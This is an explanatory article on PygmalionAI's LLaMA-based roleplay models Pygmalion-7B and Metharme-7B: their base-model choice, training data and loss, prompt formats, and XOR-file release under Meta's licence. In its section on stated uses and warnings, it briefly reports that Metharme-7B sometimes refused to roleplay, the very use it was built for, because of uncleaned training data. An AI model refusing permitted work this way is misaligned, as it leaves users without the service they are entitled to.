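# Pygmalion-7B and Metharme-7B: PygmalionAI's roleplay models built on LLaMA

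## What were these models, and why did PygmalionAI move to LLaMA?

Pygmalion-7B and Metharme-7B are language models for roleplay with fictional characters. PygmalionAI, a group of volunteers, published both on 29 April 2023. It had adapted them from LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model that Meta had announced two months earlier. Pygmalion-7B continued the group's line of character chatbots. The user supplies a persona, a short description of a character, and the model writes that character's side of the conversation. PygmalionAI's *Pygmalion 7B*, the model's documentation page, gives its purpose as fictional conversation for entertainment and lists every other use as out of scope. The developers called Metharme-7B an "experiment" in documentation that Neko-Institute-of-Science's *metharme-7b* reproduces. They wanted a roleplay model that would also follow directions in ordinary language, such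 as a request to run a text adventure and offer three choices on every turn.

The group's best-known earlier model, Pygmalion-6B, was built on GPT-J-6B, a model from the research collective EleutherAI. GPT-J-6B and LLaMA-7B are nearly the same size, so size does not obviously explain the switch to LLaMA.

### The project and its people

PygmalionAI grew out of the work of one pseudonymous developer, 11b, whose username is 0x000011b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. 11b wrote in *11b's /wAIfu/ Toolbox* that he would build a dataset of dialogue, train an existing model on it, talk to the result, note what was poor, then adjust the dataset and start again. (The title plays on "waifu", fan slang for a beloved female character, usually from anime.) He had no graphics cards with large amounts of memory, so he could train models only by using ColossalAI, a library that reduces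 the memory needed.

*PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) describes the project's aim as conversational models "accessible to all". In December 2022 the project began collecting chat logs that volunteers had saved from Character.AI, a commercial website for talking to artificial characters. 11b wrote the script that extracted the logs. After 11b left later in 2023, two other members, Tear Gosling and Alpin Dale, became the lead developers. In PygmalionAI's *Introducing Pygmalion 2*, 11b's former colleagues called him "the most capable person we had on the team".

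Running the models at home mattered to this community. Its guide on Rentry, a site for posting plain documents, lists several programs for doing so, including one that needs no graphics card and only 4 to 8 GB of memory. In the same guide, the community asks readers to be patient about the group's promised website because the developers were working for free in their spare time.

### From base model to character

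A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities using numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training and stored in files. It cannot run without them. The "7B" in a model's name means that it has about seven billion weights.

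A base model has been trained only to continue text. Given, for example, a persona, a few lines of dialogue and the character's name followed by a colon, it will write a next line, but that line may not be in character because most of the model's training text was nothing like roleplay. To address this, developers fine-tune the model, training its existing weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. PygmalionAI's *Project Roadmap* explained fine-tuning to newcomers as feeding a model data similar to what one wants it to generate.

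Every model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. In a roleplay, the persona, the recent conversation and the reply in progress must all fit inside it. Once a chat outgrows the window, the oldest lines drop out and can no longer affect what the character does next.

PygmalionAI's first prototype was a fine-tune of OPT-350m, a Meta model with 350 million weights. Its second had 1.3 billion weights and used the donated Character.AI logs, but users reported several shortcomings. The next model was Pygmalion-6B. A note in the files of PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-6b* refers to a logbook entry dated 11 January 2023.

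According to PygmalionAI's *Pygmalion 6B*, the developers started with the weights of ConvoGPT, a conversational model of the GPT-J type, and trained them for about 5,000 steps on four Nvidia A40 graphics cards. The dataset was 56 MB of dialogue, some of it partly machine-generated, and the run covered about 48.5 million tokens. EleutherAI had trained GPT-J itself on 402 billion tokens, more than 8,000 times as many. Nearly all of Pygmalion-6B's ability in English and knowledge of people and places must therefore have come from the base model. The fine-tuning mostly taught it a format and a style, so a better dialogue dataset could improve its English and knowledge only to a limited extent.

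People still liked it. In *Any plans for higher parameter models?*, Bitsy called the model "really good" and asked for a version with 13 billion parameters or more. 11b replied that more versions of the 6B were coming, but that he lacked the computing power to fine-tune anything as large as 13B. He asked for introductions to people who had it. Another user noted that the model already had 23,000 downloads and suggested crowdfunding.

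This was awkward for a project that told newcomers in its roadmap that the bigger the model, the better its quality. If 11b could not train a bigger model, he needed a better base model of about the same size.

### GPT-J-6B and LLaMA-7B compared

GPT-J had once been a natural choice. When it came out in May 2021, it was the largest publicly available model in the style of OpenAI's GPT-3, according to EleutherAI's *GPT-J*. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 (Willison, *Introducing LLaMA*, 2023), and by March Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, was calling GPT-J "a much older model" than LLaMA.

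The figures below come from the model's documentation on Hugging Face, *GPT-J 6B*, and from the paper introducing *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), except for LLaMA's context window. *L-Eval* (2023), a study of how models handle long texts, lists that as "2k".

| | GPT-J-6B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.05 billion | 6.7 billion |
| Layers | 28 | 32 |
| Training tokens | 402 billion | 1 trillion |
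| Context window | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| HellaSwag | 66.1% | 76.1% |
| PIQA | 76.5% | 79.8% |
| WinoGrande | 65.3% | 70.1% |

The last three rows are multiple-choice tests that suit a base model because they don't require it to follow instructions. The tester gives the model the opening of an item, measures how probable it finds each completion, and counts the most probable one as its answer. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage, PIQA the sensible way to do an everyday physical task, and WinoGrande the person or object that an ambiguous sentence refers to. A roleplay model needs all three abilities to some degree, at least to keep track of which character is holding a sword. None of the tests measures how well a model writes or whether its dialogue suits the character.

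LLaMA-7B scores higher than GPT-J on all three tests. The gap is widest on HellaSwag, where GPT-J gets about 34% of items wrong and LLaMA-7B about 24%. On the other two tests, LLaMA-7B makes about one-seventh fewer errors.

Size explains little of this. LLaMA-7B has only about 11% more weights than GPT-J, and OpenAI's GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights, the same number as LLaMA-7B, scored about the same as GPT-J, with 67.4% on HellaSwag and 64.5% on WinoGrande. GPT-J was typical for its size and generation. LLaMA-7B came close on all three tests to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and scored 78.9%, 81.0% and 70.2%.

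The biggest change was the amount of training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. That gives about 1.5 × 10²² operations for GPT-J, which matches the figure in its documentation, and about 4 × 10²² for LLaMA-7B. Meta used nearly three times as much computation on a model of almost the same size, and nearly all of the increase came from training on more text.

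Touvron and colleagues did this deliberately. Earlier research had asked how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and had recommended, for example, about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion weights. Touvron and colleagues objected that this ignores the computation needed to use the model afterwards. Training happens once, but every reply takes computation in proportion to the model's size, so a small model trained for far longer than recommended can need less computation over its lifetime. They found that a 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens. They were thinking of companies and laboratories serving models at scale, but the argument applies at least as well to a hobbyist with one graphics card, since Meta had already paid for the long training and the hobbyist only had to run the model.

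Besides using more text, Meta changed some details of the network's design and filtered its web pages for quality, training a classifier to discard pages unlike those that Wikipedia cites as references. The published figures do not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of more text. Both LLaMA and GPT-J were trained on a set of books called Books3, which matters for fiction. Books3 was part of the Pile, the collection EleutherAI used to train GPT-J, and Meta took it from there.

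The comparison in the table also has weaknesses. Different teams ran the tests with different software, and EleutherAI warned that small differences of this kind can make scores hard to compare. It also warned that the Pile might contain some of the test questions, which would raise GPT-J's scores if it had any effect. The developers of OpenLLaMA, an openly licensed re-creation of LLaMA, ran all the models through the same tests and reported on Hugging Face that theirs performed comparably to both LLaMA and GPT-J on a majority of tasks. (They put GPT-J's training at 500 billion tokens, which still leaves LLaMA with twice as many.) This implies that the gap between LLaMA and GPT-J was not very large on most tasks. LLaMA-7B was still the better base, and clearly better on some tests.

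The move to LLaMA also did not let the model keep more of a conversation in context. Pygmalion-6B and Pygmalion-7B both have a context window of 2,048 tokens, perhaps 1,500 English words.

### What the developers said about the move

PygmalionAI's reasons are known only from remarks in discussion threads, and part of the explanation has to be inferred. The most direct remark is a reply in the thread *It should be a good choice to use bloom or bloomz*, where win10 had proposed building the next Pygmalion on BLOOM, another open family of models. 11b almost certainly wrote the reply, since his Hugging Face activity page lists the thread and the writer speaks as the project's developer. He had tried two small BLOOM models very early on and found them worse at English conversation than OPT and Pythia models of similar size. He wrote that LLaMA "would likely be the better base model", but he was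 waiting for Meta to decide whether to let people release fine-tunes. The thread opened no later than 27 March 2023, the date of AneliaSS's thread *S* (2023), which has a later number in the same forum.

By early spring he thought LLaMA was the better foundation, but he held back because he didn't have permission to use it. He did not say why he thought it was better. Two obvious possible reasons are the benchmark scores, which were public by then, and the LLaMA fine-tunes that other people were already making. One user in the thread urged him to follow the example of Alpaca, Stanford University's instruction-following version of LLaMA. It is unclear whether Meta ever gave him an answer. The form of the release suggests that he had none he could rely on, because PygmalionAI published the 7B models as XOR files, which were useless to anyone without a copy of LLaMA.

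A second set of reasons dates from after the release, when win10, in *Consider using the MPT-7b model to train the new pygmalion model?*, suggested yet another base. The developer went through the alternatives:

- RedPajama had a better licence than LLaMA, but it used the less popular GPT-NeoX design. LLaMA had wider software support and, he had heard, ran almost 40% faster.
- OpenLLaMA shared LLaMA's design and looked more promising on that account, but its training was unfinished.
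- MPT had a design of its own that koboldcpp, a popular program for running models at home, did not yet support. He had also heard that LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, did not work on it.

These are reasons for staying with LLaMA, and he gave them in hindsight. The 40% figure is hearsay and compares LLaMA with GPT-NeoX, not GPT-J. Still, the list shows that he was mainly considering whether volunteers could train the model and whether users had programs that could run it. He hardly mentions the quality of the text. The same considerations probably mattered in April, when the software for running LLaMA on ordinary computers was already growing quickly.

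Wanting a model that followed instructions does not by itself explain the change, because PygmalionAI could have tried its Metharme experiment on its old base, GPT-J. Willison's note of March 2023 described a Databricks team that had fine-tuned GPT-J on Alpaca's training examples and got something that felt much more like ChatGPT. LLaMA had another advantage for a group whose users kept asking for larger models. Meta had trained it in four sizes, from 7B to 65B, to the same design, so work on the smallest would carry over to the next one up.

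### The releases of 2023

11b uploaded the first version of both models on 29 April 2023, according to the file histories in PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-7b* (2023) and *metharme-7b* (2023). On 8 May he corrected Pygmalion-7B by leaving its small configuration files as plain text. The first release had encoded them along with the weights.

Larger versions followed within three weeks of the first release. As before, 11b uploaded PygmalionAI's *metharme-13b* as XOR files. By 20 May a user called TehVenom had posted complete, usable copies of both Pygmalion-13B and Metharme-13B on Hugging Face, so the originals were out by then. The shortage of computing power that had ruled out a 13B model at the time of Pygmalion-6B had evidently eased, and Alpin Dale closed the old thread asking for one, saying "we finally have 13B models". When Jackdiy asked for 30B to 65B models in *May I ask if you are considering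 expanding the dataset*, a team member replied that the group was working on scaling "up (and down!)" but would find it difficult to get past 33B.

PygmalionAI also released a smaller model, Metharme-1.3B, which Hugging Face lists as last updated on 1 July 2023. It has about a fifth as many weights as LLaMA-7B and is not built on anything from Meta. PygmalionAI's *metharme-1.3b* identifies it as a GPT-NeoX model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files. PygmalionAI could therefore publish the weights ready to download and run.

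## How were the two models trained, and how did one use them?

PygmalionAI made Pygmalion-7B and Metharme-7B by fine-tuning the same LLaMA weights on different examples, so users have to prompt them differently. Pygmalion-7B takes a persona followed by something like a script, while Metharme-7B takes instructions.

### The two training mixtures

The documentation describes Pygmalion-7B's training data in one sentence. PygmalionAI fine-tuned "version 1" on a subset of the data from Pygmalion-6B-v8-pt4, probably a development version of Pygmalion-6B. Pygmalion-6B's files include an upload by 11b with the note "part 4/10 of experiment 7 as described in logbook 2023-03-03". "Part 4" fits "pt4", though "experiment 7" does not obviously fit "v8". If the upload is v8-pt4, the data dates from about eight weeks before Pygmalion-7B's release.

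According to PygmalionAI, part of Metharme-7B's training data was regular instruction data, which pairs requests with answers. Fine-tuning on such pairs is called instruction tuning. The rest was roleplay, fictional stories and conversations "with synthetically generated instructions attached". In *Pygmalion GGML vs Metharme?*, Psychopatz asked what the new model offered over Pygmalion, and TehVenom called it a beta test. The team wanted to find out whether adding instruction data to the roleplay data made a model smarter.

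The attached instructions solve a practical problem. A story is not an answer to anything, so it doesn't fit into a collection of requests and answers. But one can work backwards from the story to a request that could have produced it. Take this invented passage:

> Mara put her ear to the vault door. Forty winters had rusted the hinges, and when the lock gave way, the shriek of metal carried to the guardhouse.

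A suitable request would be "Write a short, tense scene in which a thief opens an old vault and accidentally alerts the guards." In training, the request becomes the prompt and the passage becomes the reply the model should learn to write. For a roleplay log, the request might instead be to play Mara and stay in character. "Synthetically generated" means software wrote the requests. It could have filled in templates or used a language model to propose a request based on each passage, but PygmalionAI does not say which.

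This method is cheap, and the model learns to imitate the story's own prose. Chatbots had written the answers in much of the instruction data of the time, and Gosling and Dale warn that instruction datasets made with OpenAI's models may not suit roleplayers. But if the software writes a request that doesn't match the passage, the example teaches the model to ignore part of what the user asked for.

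PygmalionAI does not name the instruction datasets used to train Metharme-7B. When it later described the data for its next generation of models, it said it had purged several instruction datasets generated with OpenAI's GPT models, so Metharme-7B was probably trained on some of them.

### The donated chat logs

At least some of the conversations in PygmalionAI's data came from Character.AI logs that volunteers had saved with 11b's script. According to *Training data*, an anonymous guide from January 2023, the volunteers uploaded the files to a collection site. The guide also suggests anime subtitles and visual novel scripts as sources, but there is no sign that the team used either.

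PygmalionAI later published part of the collection as PIPPA, which has 25,940 conversations with 1,254 personas and a little over a million messages. Gosling and Dale report a median conversation length of 10 turns and a mean of about 40. The mean is higher because a few users had very long conversations, the longest with 11,491 turns. The most common character labels are "Anime", "Fantasy" and "Action". Each record also includes the character's description and greeting, and sometimes example dialogue.

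Volunteers wrote one side of these conversations and Character.AI's model wrote the other, which is why Gosling and Dale call the dataset "partially synthetic". A model that learns the character's part from these logs is imitating a commercial chatbot, much as Alpaca imitated one of OpenAI's models.

Contributors could allow PygmalionAI to publish their logs or only to train on them. Gosling and Dale write that PIPPA contains only logs whose contributors had "explicitly granted permission" for public distribution. *Training dataset?*, a discussion from April 2023, makes that claim look too strong. A user called Merry pointed out there that the upload form had the public option selected by default, and Merry had made a roleplay public by mistake because of it. 11b replied that he was "very certain" the same was true of a significant portion of contributors. He didn't think they should start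 again with a private default, partly because changes to Character.AI's website had broken his script and he was no longer adding new logs.

The data also still contained personal information. 11b had promised that the script would remove usernames, display names and email addresses, but it missed cases he had not anticipated. Several people asked him to take their logs out of the public set. He was trying to filter the data again before publishing it, but a strict filter made it unusable for training and a loose one let personal details through. By 23 April he had nevertheless given the data privately to 11 people who said they would train models on it. He complained in sweetamino's thread that none of them had released anything.

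For the published version, Gosling and Dale scanned the logs for personal details and redacted what they found, though they concede that some may remain. They also say that nobody checked all of the submitted logs, so quality varies and some material may be inappropriate.

We can infer fairly safely that these logs went into Pygmalion-7B. The team began collecting them to fine-tune Pygmalion models, and PygmalionAI says that Pygmalion-6B was trained on the logs submitted before its release. Pygmalion-7B's training data, a subset of a later 6B version's, would almost certainly include some of them. The inference is weaker for Metharme-7B, whose documentation mentions only "conversations". PIPPA can't be treated as the training set of either model, because it leaves out the logs that contributors marked private, which the project was free to train on. Tear Gosling said in the April thread that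 the public portion was larger than the private one.

### Learning from the reply

PygmalionAI trained both models with supervised fine-tuning, in which each example pairs an input with a target text. The team's program, published on GitHub as *training-code*, takes a file with one prompt and reply per line. The prompt serves as context, and the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is calculated only on the reply.

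That score is the loss, a number that training tries to make smaller. Call the prompt x, and call the tokens of the reply y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. For one example,

loss = −(1/n) × [log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where P(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second token of the reply after reading the prompt and the first token. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the same goal for supervised fine-tuning in general, which is to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the target given the input.

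Suppose a reply has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.77. The program then changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. If the probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.44. After many such changes, the model tends to produce replies like those in the data.

Every probability in the formula depends on the prompt, but the model isn't trained to predict the prompt itself. In a roleplay example, the model learns to write the character's next message, not the persona or the user's messages. In the Character.AI logs, the volunteers' own writing would have served only as context.

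The program adds an end-of-text token to every reply, so the model learns when to stop. PygmalionAI says both 7B models produce this token when a response is complete. Software that runs the model can then end the turn before the model starts writing the user's next line.

PygmalionAI probably trained the 7B models this way. The instructions for *training-code* include a sample training line with the same user and model markers that Metharme uses, and they mention a memory-saving option that the team had tested properly only on LLaMA. A quirk of the larger Metharme-13B also suggests this. PygmalionAI says that model always begins its reply with a start-of-text token, an "accidental side-effect". That would happen if the program converted prompts and replies into tokens separately, because LLaMA's tokenizer normally puts such a token at the front of each text. However, the team did not always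 leave the prompt out of the loss, since the settings it published for Pygmalion-2, the next generation, include it.

The documentation for the 7B models leaves out most of what someone would need to repeat the training, including the amount of data, the proportions of Metharme's mixture, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the number of passes through the data and the hardware. *training-code* lists sample settings, including a learning rate of 0.00001 and a single pass, but they are a starting point for Pythia-410M, which has about one-seventeenth as many weights as LLaMA-7B.

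It is also unclear whether the team changed all of the weights in the 7B models. It trained Metharme-13B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and then merged the additions into the base model. The only description in the 7B documentation is "supervised fine-tuning", which could mean LoRA or training all of the weights. Some of the missing details may be in the team's experiment logbooks, which Henk717 traced to GitHub in *Logbook Location*. PygmalionAI published more about other models, including the token count and graphics cards for Pygmalion-6B and nearly the whole configuration for Pygmalion-2.

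### Writing a prompt for each model

Suppose a user wants to talk to Iora, an airship captain, and opens with "Can you fly me to the capital?" The software that runs the model has to turn this into one continuous text, in a different form for each of the two models.

| Part of the text | Pygmalion-7B | Metharme-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Character | "Iora's Persona:", then "Iora is a tired airship captain who distrusts strangers." | A system marker, then "Play Iora, a tired airship captain who distrusts strangers. Keep every reply under fifty words." |
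| Divider | The word START in angle brackets, on its own line | None |
| Earlier conversation | One line per message, each beginning with "Iora" or "You" and a colon | A user or model marker before each message |
| New message | "You" and a colon, then the question | A user marker, then the question |
| Cue for the reply | "Iora" and a colon, with nothing after it | A model marker, with nothing after it |

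Pygmalion's format is close to one a base model can already follow. The START marker separates the description from the dialogue, and PygmalionAI tells users to copy it exactly. Pygmalion-7B kept the format of earlier Pygmalion models, so the usual chat programs already supported it.

Pygmalion-7B's format has no separate place for instructions. A user could write "Iora keeps her replies short" into the persona, but that describes Iora rather than instructing the model. In Metharme's format, the system text can describe a character, set the rules of a game or supply facts outside the dialogue. The user can also give instructions in an ordinary message. PygmalionAI came to prefer this format and used it for Pygmalion-2.

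With some ingenuity, a user could also get Pygmalion-7B to act as a general assistant. PygmalionAI's example gives it the persona of a highly intelligent language model "trained to comply with user requests" and asks it what Zork is. The sample answer correctly describes an early text adventure but wrongly gives MACRO-10 as the original's programming language. Its developers wrote it in MDL at MIT.

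### Fitting a conversation into 2,048 tokens

Neither model stores anything between replies, so the software resends the original directions and the whole conversation on each turn, and the prompt keeps growing. In PygmalionAI's text-adventure example, the player types "Start!", gets a scene outside an abandoned house with three options, and answers "go inside". The next prompt contains the directions, "Start!", the whole first scene and "go inside".

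The context window of 2,048 tokens has to hold both that prompt and the new reply. Suppose Iora's description takes 300 tokens, the software reserves 200 for her next reply, each user message takes 40, and each of Iora's past replies takes 120. A complete exchange then takes 160 tokens.

When the user sends a tenth message, there are nine earlier exchanges:

300 + (9 × 160) + 40 + 200 = 1,980 tokens

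This fits, with 68 tokens to spare. At the eleventh message there are ten earlier exchanges, and the total is 2,140 tokens. That is 92 over the limit, so the oldest messages drop out. If Iora said in her first reply that she had hidden a map under the deck, that line is no longer in the model's input. Her next reply may name a different hiding place or deny that there is a map.

The description should not drop out in the same way, or the model would lose the details of the character it is playing. For Metharme-7B, PygmalionAI recommends keeping the system text fixed at the start and letting a "sliding window" move over the conversation. Pygmalion-7B's format also keeps the persona at the top, with only recent dialogue below it. A longer description leaves less room for dialogue. If Iora's description took 800 tokens instead of 300, only six earlier exchanges would fit.

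By the same arithmetic, the median PIPPA conversation of 10 turns, or five exchanges, would fit easily. A conversation of average length, about 40 turns, would need about 3,200 tokens for the dialogue alone.

### Stated uses and warnings

PygmalionAI intended both Pygmalion-7B and Metharme-7B for entertainment only. The documentation puts everything except fictional writing out of scope, even though Metharme was partly meant to follow instructions.

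In the documentation for both models, PygmalionAI warns that it did not fine-tune them to be "safe and harmless", and that the training data for both LLaMA and the fine-tunes was known to contain profanity and lewd or otherwise offensive text. The models might produce such text even when the prompt contains nothing offensive. Their output might also "often be factually wrong or misleading", as the answer about Zork was.

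The warning about unprompted content follows from the training, which pushes a model to match the replies in its data, even a lewd reply to an innocent message. Metharme-7B also sometimes refused to roleplay, because the team had not cleaned its training data properly.

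## Why were the weights published as XOR files, and what did that achieve?

PygmalionAI's models were versions of LLaMA with altered weights, and Meta controlled access to LLaMA. The group therefore published XOR files, which anyone who already had LLaMA-7B could use to rebuild the models. PygmalionAI gave "licensing concerns" as its reason and did not elaborate.

### Meta's terms and the leak

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* lets whoever accepts it copy, distribute and make derivative works of the software "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". A fine-tuned model is probably a derivative work, which is a new work based on an existing one. The licence holder cannot pass this permission on to others. Anyone who distributes a derivative must include a copy of the licence and a copyright notice. A breach ends the licence automatically, and Meta can also end it at any time by giving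 notice.

Under these terms a researcher could arguably have published a fine-tuned LLaMA outright. PygmalionAI had a weaker case because it made its models for entertainment, which is hard to describe as research. The people downloading them would also have had no licence of their own. When it announced LLaMA, Meta said it would grant access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people affiliated with government or civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories. Publishing a fine-tune openly would have bypassed that screening.

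The screening failed almost at once, when a member of the message board 4chan posted a link in early March 2023 that let anyone download the weights. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak. It said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

Meta also tried to stop the copies from spreading. Its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository through which people were downloading LLaMA. GitHub applied the request to llama-dl and its copies, 403 repositories in all. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload LLaMA weights. Less than six weeks later, PygmalionAI published its own LLaMA models on Hugging Face.

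### Two ways to publish a difference

OpenAssistant, a project building an open chat assistant, had already faced the same problem. It told users that Meta's licence prevented it from distributing LLaMA-based models directly, and offered XOR files and a script, xor_codec.py, to decode them. PygmalionAI adapted the script.

XOR compares two files one bit at a time. It gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. Here is one invented byte, which is eight bits:

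| | Byte |
|---|---|
| LLaMA | 10110010 |
| Fine-tuned model | 10110111 |
| XOR file | 00000101 |

The two 1s in the last row mark the bits that differ. To recover the fine-tuned byte, a user XORs the last row with LLaMA's byte, which flips those two bits and turns 10110010 into 10110111.

The same operation encodes and decodes the tuned file because XORing any value with itself gives zero. If B is LLaMA's file, T is the tuned file and ⊕ means XOR, the publisher computes the published file X = T ⊕ B. The user then recovers the tuned file by computing X ⊕ B = T ⊕ B ⊕ B = T.

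LLaMA works somewhat like a key, but the XOR file is less opaque than a properly encrypted one because it contains zeros wherever the LLaMA and Pygmalion files match. For example, Pygmalion-7B's main tokenizer file has the same checksum as the LLaMA tokenizer that OpenAssistant lists, so its XOR version must have been about 500 kB of zeros.

The developers of Vicuna, another chatbot built on LLaMA, also published weight differences to comply with Meta's licence, but calculated them by subtraction. They released these "delta weights" through their software project, FastChat. If a weight is 0.500 in LLaMA and 0.503 in Vicuna, the delta is 0.003, and the user adds it to LLaMA's 0.500. FastChat's script matches each delta to a LLaMA weight by name, so it doesn't matter where in a file the weight is stored.

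With XOR, by contrast, the position of every byte matters. But XOR restores the original exactly, whereas adding 16-bit numbers can introduce small rounding errors. XOR also needs much less memory, because the script can work through a file in small pieces. FastChat's ordinary conversion needed around 30 GB for a 7B model, and a slower option kept this under 16 GB.

### How xor_codec.py rebuilds the model

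The user gives the script three folders: one for the finished model, one with PygmalionAI's XOR files and one with LLaMA. For each file it then does the following:

1. It reads 4,096 bytes from the XOR file and 4,096 from the LLaMA file of the same name.
2. If the LLaMA block is shorter, it adds zeros to the end. If the LLaMA block is longer, it cuts off the excess.
3. It XORs the two blocks and writes the result to a new file.
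4. It moves on to the next blocks, and stops when the XOR file runs out.

The finished file is always as long as the XOR file. If the LLaMA file is shorter, it is padded with zeros. XORing a byte with zero leaves it unchanged, so decoding still works, but any part of the tuned file that extends past the end of LLaMA's appears undisguised in the XOR file. This should hardly matter for the main weight files, which hold the same number of weights in both models.

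PygmalionAI's sample command ends with the option "--decode", but the script never checks for it. Without compression, the script runs the same function whether the user wants to encode or decode.

The script also cannot check whether it has the right LLaMA file. If the LLaMA byte in the example were 10110011 instead of 10110010, decoding would give 10110110, which is wrong by one bit. If the user's file had one extra byte near the beginning, the script would pair every later byte with the wrong one and produce gigabytes of nonsense without reporting an error.

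This was a real risk because users had to convert LLaMA from the format Meta supplied to that of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, before they could apply the XOR files. Two conversions can contain the same weights and still differ as files, for example because different software versions save additional information differently. OpenAssistant told users to install exact versions of Python and several libraries, and warned that the wrong version of any of them could make the weights incompatible. It had tested its process only on Linux. PygmalionAI asked users to run the conversion script that matched their own version of Transformers, which left more room for variation.

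Users could check the rebuilt files with MD5 checksums. An MD5 checksum is a string of 32 characters computed from a file's contents, and changing even one bit almost certainly gives a different string. If a rebuilt file's checksum matched the one PygmalionAI published, the reconstruction had worked. PygmalionAI listed checksums only for the finished model, while OpenAssistant also published them for the original LLaMA files and the converted files, so its users could find which step had gone wrong.

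Publishing the weights as XOR files saved no space. PygmalionAI published two weight files of 9.98 GB and 3.5 GB, about 13.5 GB in total, which is the full size of a model with 6.7 billion weights stored in two bytes each. A user also needed room for a converted copy of LLaMA and for the decoded model, bringing the total to roughly 40 GB if LLaMA's weights also take two bytes each. The script can compress XOR files, but PygmalionAI's instructions did not use that option.

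### The broken configuration files

Some users followed the instructions and still got a model that would not load. qvrty reported in *Workaround for the corrupted jsons* that the weight files had the right checksums but three small configuration files came out as "corrupted gibberish". Another user had tried Ubuntu, macOS and Windows with the same result.

These were JSON files, plain text files with settings such as the model type. 11b replied that a couple of them had contained folder paths from his computer. Another person's converted LLaMA would have different text there, so the bytes no longer lined up. He called this "a stupid oversight" and suggested copying the JSON files from LLaMA in the meantime.

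One user asked why he couldn't release the JSON files as they were, since they were presumably not under copyright. On 8 May he did so, and changed the script to copy them without decoding. He explained that he had encoded them only because OpenAssistant's script did, and said he doubted that Meta would cause legal trouble over them. He had adopted another project's whole procedure, including this unnecessary step, without carefully analysing the licence to decide which files to encode.

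### Ready-made copies

By the time of that fix, most people no longer needed the script. The hosting service Featherless' listing *TehVenom/Pygmalion-7b-Merged-Safetensors* (2023) dates TehVenom's merged copy of Pygmalion-7B to 30 April, the day after the release. Merged weights are complete, so users who downloaded them needed neither a separate copy of LLaMA nor the conversion. Neko-Institute-of-Science posted another merged copy, also made from the XOR files.

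Quantized copies came next. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so a 4-bit version of a 7B model takes up roughly a quarter as much space as the 16-bit original, plus some overhead. The documentation for one 4-bit copy says its maker had already applied the XOR files. That copy was for koboldcpp, which needed an update first. Without it, koboldcpp could not stop at the end-of-text token, so the model kept writing until its output became gibberish.

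Users began trying to quantize the model on the day of its release, but the conversion tools did not accept bfloat16, the number format PygmalionAI had used. In *Reasoning behind bfloat instead of float?*, xzuyn asked why the group had chosen it when most models used ordinary 16-bit numbers. A team member explained that the ordinary format had caused numerical errors in the group's training setup. Bfloat16 covers a wider range of values with less precision, and converting it to the ordinary 16-bit format could lose information. Others in the thread pointed out that converting it to 32-bit numbers first would lose nothing. Nobody there had measured the effect on quality, and one person doubted that the difference would be visible after reducing the weights to 4 bits.

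llama.cpp's *readme : add TOC and Pygmalion instructions* kept to the official route. llama.cpp is a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers. Its instructions told users to obtain LLaMA, convert it, apply the XOR files and then quantize the result, and the project banned links to model downloads anywhere in its repository.

By contrast, Runpod, which rents out graphics cards, directed readers to TehVenom's merged copies of both models. Its *Pygmalion-7b from PygmalionAI has been released, and it's amazing* noted that the XOR files needed "a fair bit of setup" and gave commands for downloading the merged copies, whose combined size it put at about 10 GB. That figure looks wrong, since two complete 16-bit models would take about 27 GB.

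Merged copies also made it possible to recover LLaMA-7B itself. XOR is reversible, so anyone with an exact copy of the finished Pygmalion-7B files could combine them with PygmalionAI's XOR files to get the original LLaMA weights. The XOR files therefore protected LLaMA only while nobody published the finished model, though few people would have bothered to recover LLaMA this way when it was already circulating.

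PygmalionAI could not have undone any of this by deleting its own files. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, September 2026) studied later models, published between January 2024 and March 2026, and concluded that repackaged copies keep a model available after its original disappears.

### Good faith or formality?

In vgoklani's thread *What exactly does xor_codec.py do?*, a user remarked that Meta could just support open research. An OpenAssistant member replied that Meta didn't, "so for now we distribute XORs to comply with their license". PygmalionAI's conduct fits the same explanation. It sent users to Meta's application form, and its page for Pygmalion-7B still offers only XOR files. The history of PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-13b* (2023) shows that the group also uploaded its larger model as XOR files, on 18 May, more than two weeks after merged copies of the 7B model had appeared.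 By then it could hardly have expected XOR files to keep people from using the model without Meta's approval, so it seems to have cared about not distributing LLaMA's weights itself.

There is also good evidence that the procedure had become a formality. Nobody checked whether a user had obtained LLaMA from Meta or from the leak, and the files worked equally well with either. The European Open Source AI Index notes that leaked weights were "in wide circulation" in its entry on another LLaMA model released as a difference. For people who could not get LLaMA, OpenAssistant's instructions suggested another model that users had reported would work as the base. On 22 June 2023, FastChat stopped using deltas and published merged Vicuna weights, although that version was still built on the first LLaMA and Meta had not yet released Llama 2.

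Within a day, the XOR release had failed to limit access. It may have done more to protect PygmalionAI, since TehVenom and others took on the risk of publishing complete weights. But the legal protection was uncertain. PygmalionAI had made the XOR files from LLaMA, and changing the file format did not turn an entertainment project into research. If the XOR files counted as derivative works, the licence required PygmalionAI to include a copy of the licence and a copyright notice with them, but the repository contained neither.

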